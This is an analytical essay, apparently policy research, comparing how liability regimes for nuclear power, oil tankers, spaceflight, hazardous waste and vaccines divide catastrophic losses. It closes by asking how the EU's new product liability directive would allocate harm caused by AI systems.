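Outside the United States, most countries with nuclear plants channel liability to the operator, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defines as making one designated party responsible while shielding others along the supply chain. American law has a similar effect. Victims can sue a supplier, but the plant's insurance and the industry pool cover the supplier too. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of Western Europe, the operator's insurance pays at least €700 million. The country where the plant stands then pays at least €500 million and the member states together pay at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The three layers total roughly a tenth of the American amount, and other operators don't contribute to any of them.

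Channelling liability to the operator spares victims from having to prove which company made the faulty part, and it saves dozens of suppliers from each insuring the same reactor. But it weakens a supplier's reason to be careful, unless the operator insists on care in the contract. This matters because the suppliers were the ones racing. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse took heavy losses selling about a dozen reactors at fixed prices to establish themselves in the market. The utilities that bought them mostly sold electricity in separate regions and were not racing one another.

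### Hostages of each other

In the example of the \$1 million precaution, the other reactor owners together would gain far more than the owner who would pay for it, so they have a reason to make sure that their fellow owners run safe plants. No single company would gain enough to justify inspecting 94 other reactors, but a jointly funded body can inspect them on every owner's behalf.

American nuclear plant owners set up such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979. It sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant, and it tells chief executives how their plants compare. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book cited in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an article on what AI policy could learn from nuclear liability. In 1987 the government shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators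 were caught sleeping on duty. The Institute had criticized the plant for years, and its blunt assessment of the company's management early the next year helped push out the top executives.

Safety improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this came from mutual inspection, because the government tightened its own rules over the same period.

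The pool probably wasn't what made the owners watch each other, either. Congress had created it in 1975, but the owners founded the Institute only after Three Mile Island, when each still owed at most \$5 million per reactor for someone else's accident. They had more to fear from the public, which might have demanded the closure of every plant after a second accident. The owners would have shared that loss too, and it would have been far larger than their payments to the pool.

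Insurers also monitor nuclear plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that they put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each site, although the policy limit caps their losses from the worst accidents.

Mutual inspection is easier when companies aren't competing mainly with each other. Reactor owners compete mainly with other sources of power. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that seven of the 13 American reactors that closed between 2013 and April 2022 could not compete in their regional electricity markets, where the main competition was natural gas and renewables. An owner therefore loses almost nothing by helping another plant run safely. In a technology race, an inspector from a rival company could learn trade secrets and would have a reason to find faults that delayed the leader.

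### Is the cap a subsidy?

If an accident does \$50 billion of harm, victims or taxpayers bear \$33.7 billion of it. The liability cap therefore benefits reactor owners even if no such accident ever happens. It is worth about \$340,000 a year per reactor if each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing that accident, and \$3.4 million if the chance is one in 10,000. Most of the dispute is about this probability, which nobody can observe directly.

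From 1959 to 1982 the cap was much lower, at \$560 million, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to infer the chance of a large accident from the premiums insurers charged for smaller ones. They put the subsidy at about \$60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and about \$22 million after Congress enlarged the pool in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found a mistake in the calculation and reduced the later figure to about \$2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about \$600,000.

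*Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts Price-Anderson with the federal program for terrorism insurance. It calls the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it made insured parties less careful. The contrast is fair for the nuclear industry pool, because reactor owners fund it themselves, but it doesn't apply to harm above \$16.3 billion.

Removing the cap would not necessarily make the owner pay. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Tokyo Electric, the owner of the Fukushima plant. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has come to more than 10 trillion yen, roughly four times the American total. The company could not have paid this without government support, so it was judgment-proof for most of the harm. But its shareholders lost nearly everything, and the state took control. Without a cap, shareholders can lose their whole investment, whereas the American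 cap limits what a company owes the public to \$165.9 million per reactor, however rich the company is.

### Ships and the oil they carry

Shipowners and the companies that receive the oil both pay for oil tanker spills. Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for oil pollution and must carry insurance if the ship holds more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy oil as cargo. The owner of a small tanker owes at most about \$6 million, and the limit rises with the ship's size to about \$119 million for the largest, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2025) of the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental funds that compensate spill victims.

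The owner escapes liability only if the damage resulted from an act of war or a grave natural disaster, or was caused wholly by a third party's sabotage or by a public authority's failure to maintain lights or other navigational aids. The owner's liability is limited unless the owner caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. Claimants generally cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the ship's manager.

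Once the shipowner reaches its limit, the 1992 Fund pays until victims have received a total of about \$270 million. Countries can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to about \$997 million. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay for both funds, in proportion to the oil they receive. Shipowners have voluntarily agreed to repay half of what the Supplementary Fund spends, and owners of small tankers also repay some of what the 1992 Fund spends.

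Suppose a tanker with a tonnage of 100,000 causes a spill that does \$500 million of damage in a country that belongs to both funds. At the April 2025 exchange rate, the bill divides as follows:

| Part of the damage | Shipowner | Oil receivers |
|---|---|---|
| First \$86 million | \$86 million | nothing |
| From \$86 million to \$270 million | nothing | \$184 million |
| From \$270 million to \$500 million | \$115 million | \$115 million |
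| Total | \$201 million | \$299 million |

The shipowner bears about 40 percent. According to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, the two sides have agreed to correct the balance if a review shows that either has borne more than 60 percent of the total cost of claims.

In a country that belongs only to the 1992 Fund, \$230 million of victims' losses would go unpaid. There was a similar shortfall after the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002. Spanish courts put the damage at about €1.6 billion, but the treaties provided only about €172 million. The Supplementary Fund opened in 2005 and has not yet had to pay for a spill. By the end of 2025, the 1992 Fund had 123 member states, and 34 had joined or agreed to join the Supplementary Fund, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

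The shipowner's incentive to be careful varies with the size of the spill. The owner bears all of the first \$86 million, none of the next \$184 million and half of the rest, although an insurer pays most of the owner's share and can raise the premium if the owner has a bad record. The oil receivers have hardly any reason to choose safe ships. A refinery that receives 10 million of the roughly 1.4 billion tonnes delivered each year pays about 0.7 percent of the 1992 Fund's share of a large spill, whether or not the ship carried its oil. For the fund's general costs and smaller claims, it owed only about £55,000 for 2025, at a rate of about half a penny per tonne in the latest decision by the IOPC Funds (2025). If victims could sue the company that chartered the ship, that company would have much more reason to check the hull.

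The system also relies on ships having insurance. The funds are worried about the "dark fleet" of often old and poorly insured ships that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. When a shipowner can't or won't pay, oil receivers pay instead, so careful companies end up covering losses caused by careless ones.

The United States does not belong to these funds. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, the owner or operator of a ship is strictly liable up to a limit, but the limit disappears in cases of gross negligence or if the spill resulted from breaking a federal safety rule. This combines strict liability with something like negligence, since owners can count on the limit only if they follow the rules. The Coast Guard raises the limits with inflation to preserve their deterrent effect.

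A federal trust fund pays for cleanup and damages that the responsible party doesn't cover. It held \$9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Most of the money came from a tax of nine cents a barrel, which expired at the end of 2025 under the law as the IRS described it in January 2026. Like the international levy, the tax charged every company the same amount per barrel, so no company could lower its tax by being careful.

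Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 2 a year in the 2010s. Liability may have helped, but governments also required double hulls and navigation improved, and these effects are difficult to separate. Oil shipping also differs from a race for a single prize. Tanker operators carry much the same cargo at a going rate, like the taxi drivers in Shavell's model, and a captain who takes a dangerous shortcut doesn't win the whole market.

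### Rockets and the states behind them

In spaceflight, a government can owe compensation for an accident caused by a private company. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space objects do on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault, but it pays for damage in space only if it was at fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility. The convention sets no upper limit on compensation, and if there are several launching states, the victim's country can claim the full sum from any of them.

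In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon before the 1972 Space Liability Convention existed.

A government that must pay for private accidents has a reason to supervise the companies. In the United States, a launch company needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews the danger to the public. In 1988, Congress set up the current system for dividing losses partly because of the space treaties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains.

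The company must first insure itself for the "maximum probable loss", which the FAA calculates for each license. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* caps this required insurance at \$500 million for harm to the public, or at whatever amount insurers will sell at a reasonable price if that is less. The figure is often around \$100 million, according to industry representatives in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024).

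The federal government pays next, up to \$1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or about \$4 billion today, but only if Congress provides the money and the harm doesn't result from the company's willful misconduct. This coverage applies only to license applications that arrive by September 30, 2028, under the current text in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. The company is liable for any losses above the government's limit.

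The government's promise to cover losses above a launch company's insurance may be a very small subsidy. The FAA sets the required insurance high enough that, by its own estimate, the harm from a launch has no more than a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding it. At those odds, the expected cost to the government of a \$4 billion payment is \$400. The industry committee wants to loosen the threshold to one in a million, which would let companies buy less insurance and raise the government's maximum expected cost to \$4,000 per launch.

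These sums are only as reliable as the FAA's estimates. The GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) that the FAA's review of its own method had not fully met Congress's requirements. There is little experience to check the estimates against. When the GAO compared national systems in *Commercial Space Launches*, no claim from the public had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance. The GAO also cited studies showing that China, France and Russia put no limit on what their governments would pay. The American system was partly meant to help American companies compete abroad, so governments were competing by taking on risk for their launch industries.

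Companies and customers involved in a launch must also agree not to sue each other. If a rocket explodes with a satellite on board, these waivers mean the launch company owes the satellite's owner nothing. But the company still loses its rocket, and future customers will know about the explosion. These consequences probably do more to encourage reliability than the small chance of a claim from the public, although even a reliable rocket can endanger people if it flies over a town.

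Of the three industries, spaceflight today comes closest to a race in which one company takes most of the prize. SpaceX conducts about five of every six American launches, including launches of its own satellites. But rivals can still enter the market. SpaceX's lead also comes partly from launching and landing the same rockets many times, so a company that loses rockets through carelessness has trouble building a similar lead.

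### Charging several firms at once

When several companies contribute to a harm and nobody can tell their contributions apart, one American rule can require a company to pay the others' shares as well as its own. Another limits each company's payment to a share based on its sales.

The Superfund law of 1980 covers the cleanup of hazardous waste sites. It imposes strict liability on a site's owners and operators, the companies that sent the waste, and some of those that transported it. If the harm can't be divided, they are also jointly and severally liable, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one of them. That party can then sue the others for their shares.

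Suppose ten companies sent equal amounts of waste to a dump, and cleaning it up costs \$50 million. If six have gone bankrupt, the other four pay \$12.5 million each instead of \$5 million. If only one is left, it pays everything. A rich company, unlike one close to bankruptcy, therefore has a reason to find out who else uses a dump before sending waste there, much as reactor owners have a reason to watch each other. The law also makes companies pay for waste they buried before 1980, although it can't make them more careful about that waste. When no one can pay, the government can draw on a trust fund financed partly by another tax on oil, which the IRS put at 18 cents a barrel for 2026.

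The other rule comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a case about the pregnancy drug DES. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES decades earlier, and Sindell could not find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California decided in 1980 that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills. A company with 20 percent of the market would owe \$200,000 of a \$1 million award. In 1988 the court added that no company has to cover another's share, so victims bear the shares of makers that are bankrupt or missing from the case.

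If all the pills are equally dangerous, each company ends up paying for about as much harm as it caused. A company that makes a safer pill still pays the same amount per sale as the others, so it gains less from being careful.

In a race, market-share liability comes close to making the winner pay. In the two-firm game, suppose a Fast firm facing a Careful rival gets 90 percent of the customers, instead of a 90 percent chance of getting all of them. Only the Fast firm's product can cause harm, but both firms pay by market share. With a prize of 100 and an accident risk of 0.2, the harm at which each outcome changes is:

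| Who pays | Mutual care becomes an equilibrium | Mutual haste stops being one |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm for its own product | 222 | 400 |
| Both firms by market share | 247 | 488 |
| Both firms equally | 444 | 4,000 |

If each firm pays for the losses its own product causes, the thresholds are the same as under winner-only liability. Dividing losses by market share deters haste almost as well, because a firm that gains customers through speed also pays for most of the losses, and would pay for all of them if it took the whole market. An equal split, like the one among American reactors, deters haste much less, as it did when only one firm could win.

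### How close do these rules come to the models?

None of the regimes makes only the winner of a race pay, and few of them share a loss equally:

| Regime | Pays first | Pays next | Bears the rest | Compared with winner-only and shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | The site's insurer, \$500 million | All reactor owners, to a total of \$16.3 billion | Victims or taxpayers | Shared loss above \$500 million |
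| Paris Convention | The operator's insurer, at least €700 million | Member states, to a total of at least €1.5 billion | Victims or taxpayers | Neither; other operators pay nothing |
| Oil tankers under the treaties | The shipowner, up to \$119 million | Mostly oil receivers, to a total of \$997 million | Victims | Loss shared mainly by customers |
| US oil spills | The ship's owner or operator, up to a limit | A fund built up from an oil tax | Victims or taxpayers | Loss shared by oil companies and their customers |
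| US spaceflight | The company's insurer, often about \$100 million | The government, up to about \$4 billion | The launch company | Like winner-only for a dominant company, up to the insured amount |
| Superfund | Any solvent contributor | Other contributors it can sue | A fund financed by taxes | Loss shared by those who can still pay |
| Market-share liability | Each maker, by sales | No one | Victims, for missing makers | Winner-only if one firm takes the market |

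Limits on liability would cause more trouble in a race than they have in these industries. A limit has the same effect as a lack of assets. In the two-firm game, if the winner never owes more than 222, which is over twice the prize, both firms choose Fast however much harm an accident could do. The most a reactor owner can owe to the industry pool, \$165.9 million per reactor, is about 1 percent of what each of the two newest American reactors cost to build. Reactor owners are careful mainly because they could lose the reactor or their license. A company that expects to win a whole market by being first may consider such losses worth risking.

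## What does experience with vaccines and other products show?

Reactor owners, shipowners and launch companies pay for at least the first part of the harm they cause, usually through insurance. For many vaccines, however, Congress has moved almost all of the loss from the makers to the public. It passed laws to do this in 1976, 1986 and 2005, because makers were refusing to supply vaccines or lawmakers feared they would. The results give some idea of how firms behave when they don't expect to pay for accidents.

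Vaccine makers had good reason to fear lawsuits. In 1955 the government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on the day researchers announced that it worked, and several companies rushed out supplies. Some batches from one of them, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which left about 200 people with some degree of paralysis and killed 10. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, but the courts still made it pay damages.

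By the 1970s, a vaccine maker could lose in court even if it had made the vaccine correctly. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) describes the case of a girl who developed polio after a Texas county clinic gave her a vaccine made by Wyeth. Experts testified that she had probably caught a natural strain, but the jury blamed the vaccine. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, but in 1974 a federal appeals court held that it should also have made sure the warning reached her parents.

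### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus infected more than 200 recruits at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two of the officials in charge, describes the liability dispute that followed. In January, before the outbreak, their agency had proposed compensating people injured by recommended vaccines. The proposal came back with a handwritten note that read "This is not a problem." Later that year, the makers refused to release the swine flu vaccine unless the government protected them from claims.

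According to the National Research Council, the government had assumed companies would make the vaccine for little more than it cost them. But the makers couldn't buy insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to carry the risk themselves, largely because there was so little time for safety testing. They had a small profit to gain and a potentially enormous sum to lose, so their position was almost the opposite of that of companies racing for a large prize.

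In August, Congress made the US government the only defendant. Injured people could sue the government, which could then recover the money from a maker that had been negligent or had broken its contract. In principle, this left the makers under something like a negligence rule, but GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979) explains that they had \$230 million of liability insurance, all at public expense. The government funded the first \$10 million, which the makers insured themselves, and paid a premium of \$8.7 million for the other \$220 million. A negligent maker could therefore have used this insurance to repay the government.

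Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but officials monitoring side effects noticed more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. They stopped the program in December. They estimated the risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Compensation was slow. By December 1978 the government had received more than 3,000 claims totaling about \$3.2 billion and had paid \$36,600 on 11 of them. That year it had announced that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would no longer have to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. It then accepted liability whenever the illness began within ten weeks of vaccination. By December 1983 it had paid more than \$73 million, or less than \$2 per person vaccinated.

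Making the companies liable probably wouldn't have prevented these injuries, because more care was of little use against a side effect that nobody expected and no practical trial could detect. The vaccine had gone through the largest field trials of any flu vaccine until then, and they found no serious problem. A trial would need about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including even one case of a side effect that occurs in one in 100,000.

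Liability could still have prevented the injuries by stopping the launch. With hindsight, that would have been better for the public, because the epidemic didn't happen. If it had, the same refusal might have led to thousands of deaths. A liable maker would have paid for the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome but would have received nothing extra for the deaths it prevented.

### The 1986 compensation program

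In the early 1980s, many parents sued over injuries they blamed on DPT, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. The vaccine's price soared, and by the end of 1985 only one company still made pertussis vaccine in the United States, according to NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025). In 1986 Congress created a permanent compensation program for routine childhood vaccines. It now also covers other vaccines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

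An injured person petitions the government instead of suing the maker and doesn't have to show negligence. Court officers called special masters decide each case. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains that they use an official table listing injuries for each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must appear. If an injury fits the table, they usually presume that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove the cause.

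The program covers medical costs and lost wages, and up to \$250,000 for pain and suffering. It also pays reasonable lawyers' fees even if the petitioner loses, as a presentation at the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) noted. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Like the levies on oil, this tax doesn't depend on a company's safety record.

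The law also protects vaccine makers from some lawsuits. People with claims above \$1,000 must go through the program before they can sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). They can then reject the result and go to court, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. A company that could design a safer vaccine therefore can't be sued for continuing to sell the old design. Makers can still be liable for manufacturing mistakes.

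People had filed 30,096 petitions by August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the program. The program had compensated 13,310 petitions, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about \$5.6 billion. About 60 percent of the compensation came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A case takes two to three years on average.

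HRSA's figures for 2006 to 2024 show 11,050 compensated petitions and 5.65 billion doses, or almost two petitions per million doses, though HRSA says the program compensates about one person per million. Either rate is very low, and some of these injuries don't depend on how careful the manufacturer was. In 2017, for example, the government added shoulder injuries caused by the injection itself to the Vaccine Injury Table.

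Immunity hasn't made vaccine makers careless in any obvious way. They need a license to sell a vaccine, and they can lose their market if it turns out to be dangerous. The 1986 law also required a national system for reporting side effects (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). In 1999, reports to this system linked RotaShield, Wyeth's new rotavirus vaccine for infants, to a dangerous bowel obstruction. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine about a year after its launch.

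Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, which were developing rival vaccines, then tested them on more than 60,000 infants each, largely to look for the same problem. The compensation program already covered rotavirus vaccines, so the companies had little to fear from lawsuits. But without this evidence, regulators were unlikely to approve another rotavirus vaccine and doctors were unlikely to use one. The trials are also an example of companies learning from a leader's accident, which is one of the reasons to hold back in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model.

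American doctors also switched in the 1990s to a pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects. The program has received 3,986 petitions over the older DPT vaccine and only 619 over its main replacement, although the first figure includes many injuries from before the program began. Immunity didn't prevent the switch, but it may not have encouraged it either, since Japan had introduced vaccines of the newer type in 1981 and American makers had started work on them while they were still facing lawsuits.

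### The race for a COVID-19 vaccine

The third law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, protects makers of vaccines and treatments during a declared health emergency. People can sue them only for willful misconduct. The 1986 law's protection doesn't cover injuries to volunteers in trials, but the PREP Act can apply to vaccines still in development, as *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* points out. In 2020 the PREP Act protected companies during the race as well as after it.

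Injured people can apply to a separate program, which Congress funds from general revenue. They must file within a year of vaccination and show that the vaccine directly caused a serious injury, according to the GAO. Government staff decide the claims without hearings. The program doesn't pay for lawyers, and applicants can't appeal to a court.

Very few people have received anything. By June 2026, the program had 14,152 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and other products such as treatments, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had decided 7,407 and found 109 eligible, or about 1.5 percent, and it had paid 60. The 7,298 denials had these causes:

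| Reason for denial | Claims |
|---|---|
| The applicant didn't submit the medical records | 2,944 |
| The applicant missed the deadline | 2,633 |
| The evidence or the injury didn't meet the program's standard | 1,457 |
| The program didn't cover the product, or the claim didn't name one | 264 |

About three quarters of the denials were for missing records or late claims, so the number of awards is a poor measure of how many people the vaccines injured. KFF counted 81 payments by early 2026, including some for earlier vaccines, and 60 were under \$10,000. The largest was \$5.9 million, for a clotting disorder linked to a COVID-19 vaccine.

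So taxpayers bear part of the loss, and injured people whose claims fail bear the rest. In the two-firm game and in Kim's vaccine race, firms that pay for none of the harm neglect safety. But the firms in those models can sell without anyone's permission. Pfizer and Moderna tested their vaccines on about 44,000 and 30,000 people, respectively. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asked for safety data covering about two months after the last dose for at least half of the participants. Every company had to wait for these data, so none could get ahead by selling sooner without them.

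The companies also had reputations to protect. In September 2020, the heads of nine vaccine developers promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. That month, AstraZeneca stopped its trials around the world after a participant fell ill, and its American trial didn't restart for almost seven weeks. US regulators suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days in April 2021 after six people developed a rare clotting disorder, and demand for it never recovered.

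We can't tell from this how much difference immunity made, because every company that sold a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States had the same protection. The European Union isn't a clean comparison, because although people there could still sue, governments had agreed to reimburse the makers for certain damages.

Several other things made the race unusually fast. Governments paid for research and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, and companies built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Scientists had studied related viruses and the new mRNA technology for years. The disease was spreading so quickly that trials soon had enough infections to show whether a vaccine protected people. Some companies might not have taken part without immunity from liability, but there is no way to separate its effect from the effects of these other factors.

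The race also had more than one winner. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. In 2021 Pfizer sold about \$37 billion worth of its vaccine and Moderna about \$18 billion. A company that expects to do very well in second place has much less reason to cut safety than one that expects to get nothing for it. The advance orders made the race even less winner-take-all.

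### Does liability reduce innovation?

People who want to limit liability often argue that the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from developing new products. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to explain why the effect can go either way. A company earns a profit $b$ from a product that injures someone with probability $r$, and an injury costs the company $H$. If $O$ is the old product and $N$ is a possible new one, the company's best research effort is

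$$x=(b_N-b_O)+(r_O-r_N)H,$$

where $x$ is also the chance that the research succeeds. Higher liability increases research on products that are safer than the old one and reduces research on products that are more dangerous.

Suppose the old product earns 0.3 and has a 20 percent chance of causing an injury. Two possible new products would each earn 0.6, but one has a 10 percent chance of causing an injury and the other has a 40 percent chance. If $H$ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the chance of developing the safer product rises from 35 to 40 percent, and the chance of developing the riskier one falls from 20 to 10 percent. The company in this model has no rivals, so it doesn't risk losing a race by choosing the safer product.

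Viscusi and Moore studied large American manufacturers in several industries from 1980 to 1984. They compared what companies paid for product liability insurance with their research intensity, which is usually research spending as a share of sales. Liability costs at the sample average raised research intensity by 15 percent, so a company that would otherwise spend 2 percent of its sales on research would spend 2.3 percent. Very high liability costs reduced innovation.

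The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. That makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits over defective designs. But the comparison can't completely rule out the possibility that companies with new and complicated products do more research and also pay more for insurance, without the insurance affecting the research.

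A change in the law gives somewhat better evidence. Between 1985 and 2005, many American states limited what patients could win for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Galasso and Luo found that such a limit reduced patents on medical devices by 15 percent on average, probably because doctors who worry less about lawsuits buy fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes, such as monitors and diagnostic equipment. The drop was largest in fields where patients sue most often. The number of top-quality patents didn't fall, so the loss to medicine was probably smaller than the 15 percent drop suggests.

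In another case, more liability reduced innovation. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. Because Vitek couldn't pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont eventually won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than \$40 million, while it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. Many other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

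Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical technologies, leaving out the kinds of implants involved in the lawsuits. The two groups had grown in parallel before 1990. Over the next five years, implant patents fell substantially compared with the others, and the gap kept widening. Device makers apparently expected to run out of materials. The lawsuits were unlikely to make implants safer, because DuPont had too little at stake to justify supervising Vitek and a strong reason to leave the market. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing implants, much as nuclear law shields suppliers of reactor parts.

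Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) covers three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable: the liability shield in the 1986 vaccine law, a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare coverage of flu shots. Together they led to about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases concerned. But the recommendation and the Medicare coverage worked by increasing sales, so this figure doesn't show how much the shield contributed.

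### Safer products and earlier launches

More research doesn't necessarily mean safer products. The closest evidence on safer designs comes from a later study of CT scanners by Galasso and Luo. In 2009, newspapers began reporting that some hospitals had given patients far too much radiation. Companies responded with more patents and new products for reducing radiation. Bad publicity prompted this response, so it is hard to know how much of it came from fear of lawsuits and how much from hospitals wanting safer machines.

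Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok measured accidents directly in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to collect from the maker. This is a real drawback of liability, but the finding provides little evidence about new designs, since the planes had left the factory long before. The effect also depends on victims being able to protect themselves, which people living near a virus laboratory cannot do.

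These studies measured quite different things:

| Study | What differed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Companies' liability costs | Research spending | 15% higher at average costs, but a negative effect at very high costs |
| Galasso and Luo, malpractice | Limits on damages | Medical device patents | 15% fewer with limits |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Lawsuits against suppliers | Implant patents | Substantially fewer |
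| Finkelstein | Three policies, including the 1986 shield | Clinical trials of new vaccines | About 2.5 times as many |
| Galasso and Luo, CT scanners | Publicity about radiation | Patents and products that reduce radiation | More |
| Helland and Tabarrok | End of liability for older aircraft | Accidents | Fewer |

None of these studies measured whether liability made companies launch a given product earlier or later. A patent can come years before a product, and a count of trials doesn't show how long anyone spent on them. The swine flu program is better evidence on timing, because the makers wouldn't release their vaccine until Congress had acted. But they were holding out for a change in the law, and none of them could have won the market by releasing a vaccine first.

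None of these studies observed a race, either. The companies had competitors, but the researchers didn't record who was ahead, how close the next company was or how much more the first one would earn. Fernández Domingos and Han did observe races, but their players were competing for only £2. Testing the theory would require comparing races with similar prizes under different liability rules and following the products long enough to see which ones hurt people.

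The results on research spending are also hard to apply to a race. If liability raises research by 15 percent, the increase is useful in an industry that does too little research, but it would be mostly waste in a race like Kim's, where firms already do too much. More patents could likewise mean that several companies are working on the same invention.

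## Who would pay if an AI developer caused a disaster?

Nuclear power, oil shipping and vaccines have special laws that divide the losses from an accident. Neither the European Union nor the United States has such a law for AI, so victims of an AI disaster would have to rely on general rules about defective products and careless conduct, which mostly deal with much smaller accidents.

### Software as a product in the EU

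The EU is about to extend strict product liability to software, including AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Member states have until December 9 to write the new rules into national law. Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

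Victims have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Suppose a medical company sells an app that uses a lab's AI model to suggest insulin doses, and a wrong dose does €2 million of harm to a patient. If the model was defective, the patient can collect the full sum from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover part of it from the other. If the app maker is bankrupt, the lab pays everything. If the model was sound and the app maker used it badly, only the app maker is liable. So the loss falls on the developer and the firm that built the product, and in practice often on the richer of the two. (A small software supplier can get the app maker to waive its right to recover the money, which leaves the bill with the larger company.)

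It is hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI model, so the directive makes it easier for victims to establish a defect. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut either presumption. It also remains liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, as long as it controls the software.

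A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so a lab can't plead ignorance because it skipped a test that others knew how to run. But if every lab neglects safety research in its hurry, researchers will know less and the defense will cover more defects, which could make liability less effective at restraining the race.

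The directive sets no limit on what a company owes, unlike the laws for reactors and tankers. But only individuals can claim, and only for injuries and for damage to private property or private data. If an AI system attacked a country's computer networks, costing businesses €10 billion and destroying €100 million of people's belongings, the directive would cover only the €100 million. Businesses would have to sue for their losses under national laws, which usually require proof of fault.

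Customers can also bear financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to cover the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

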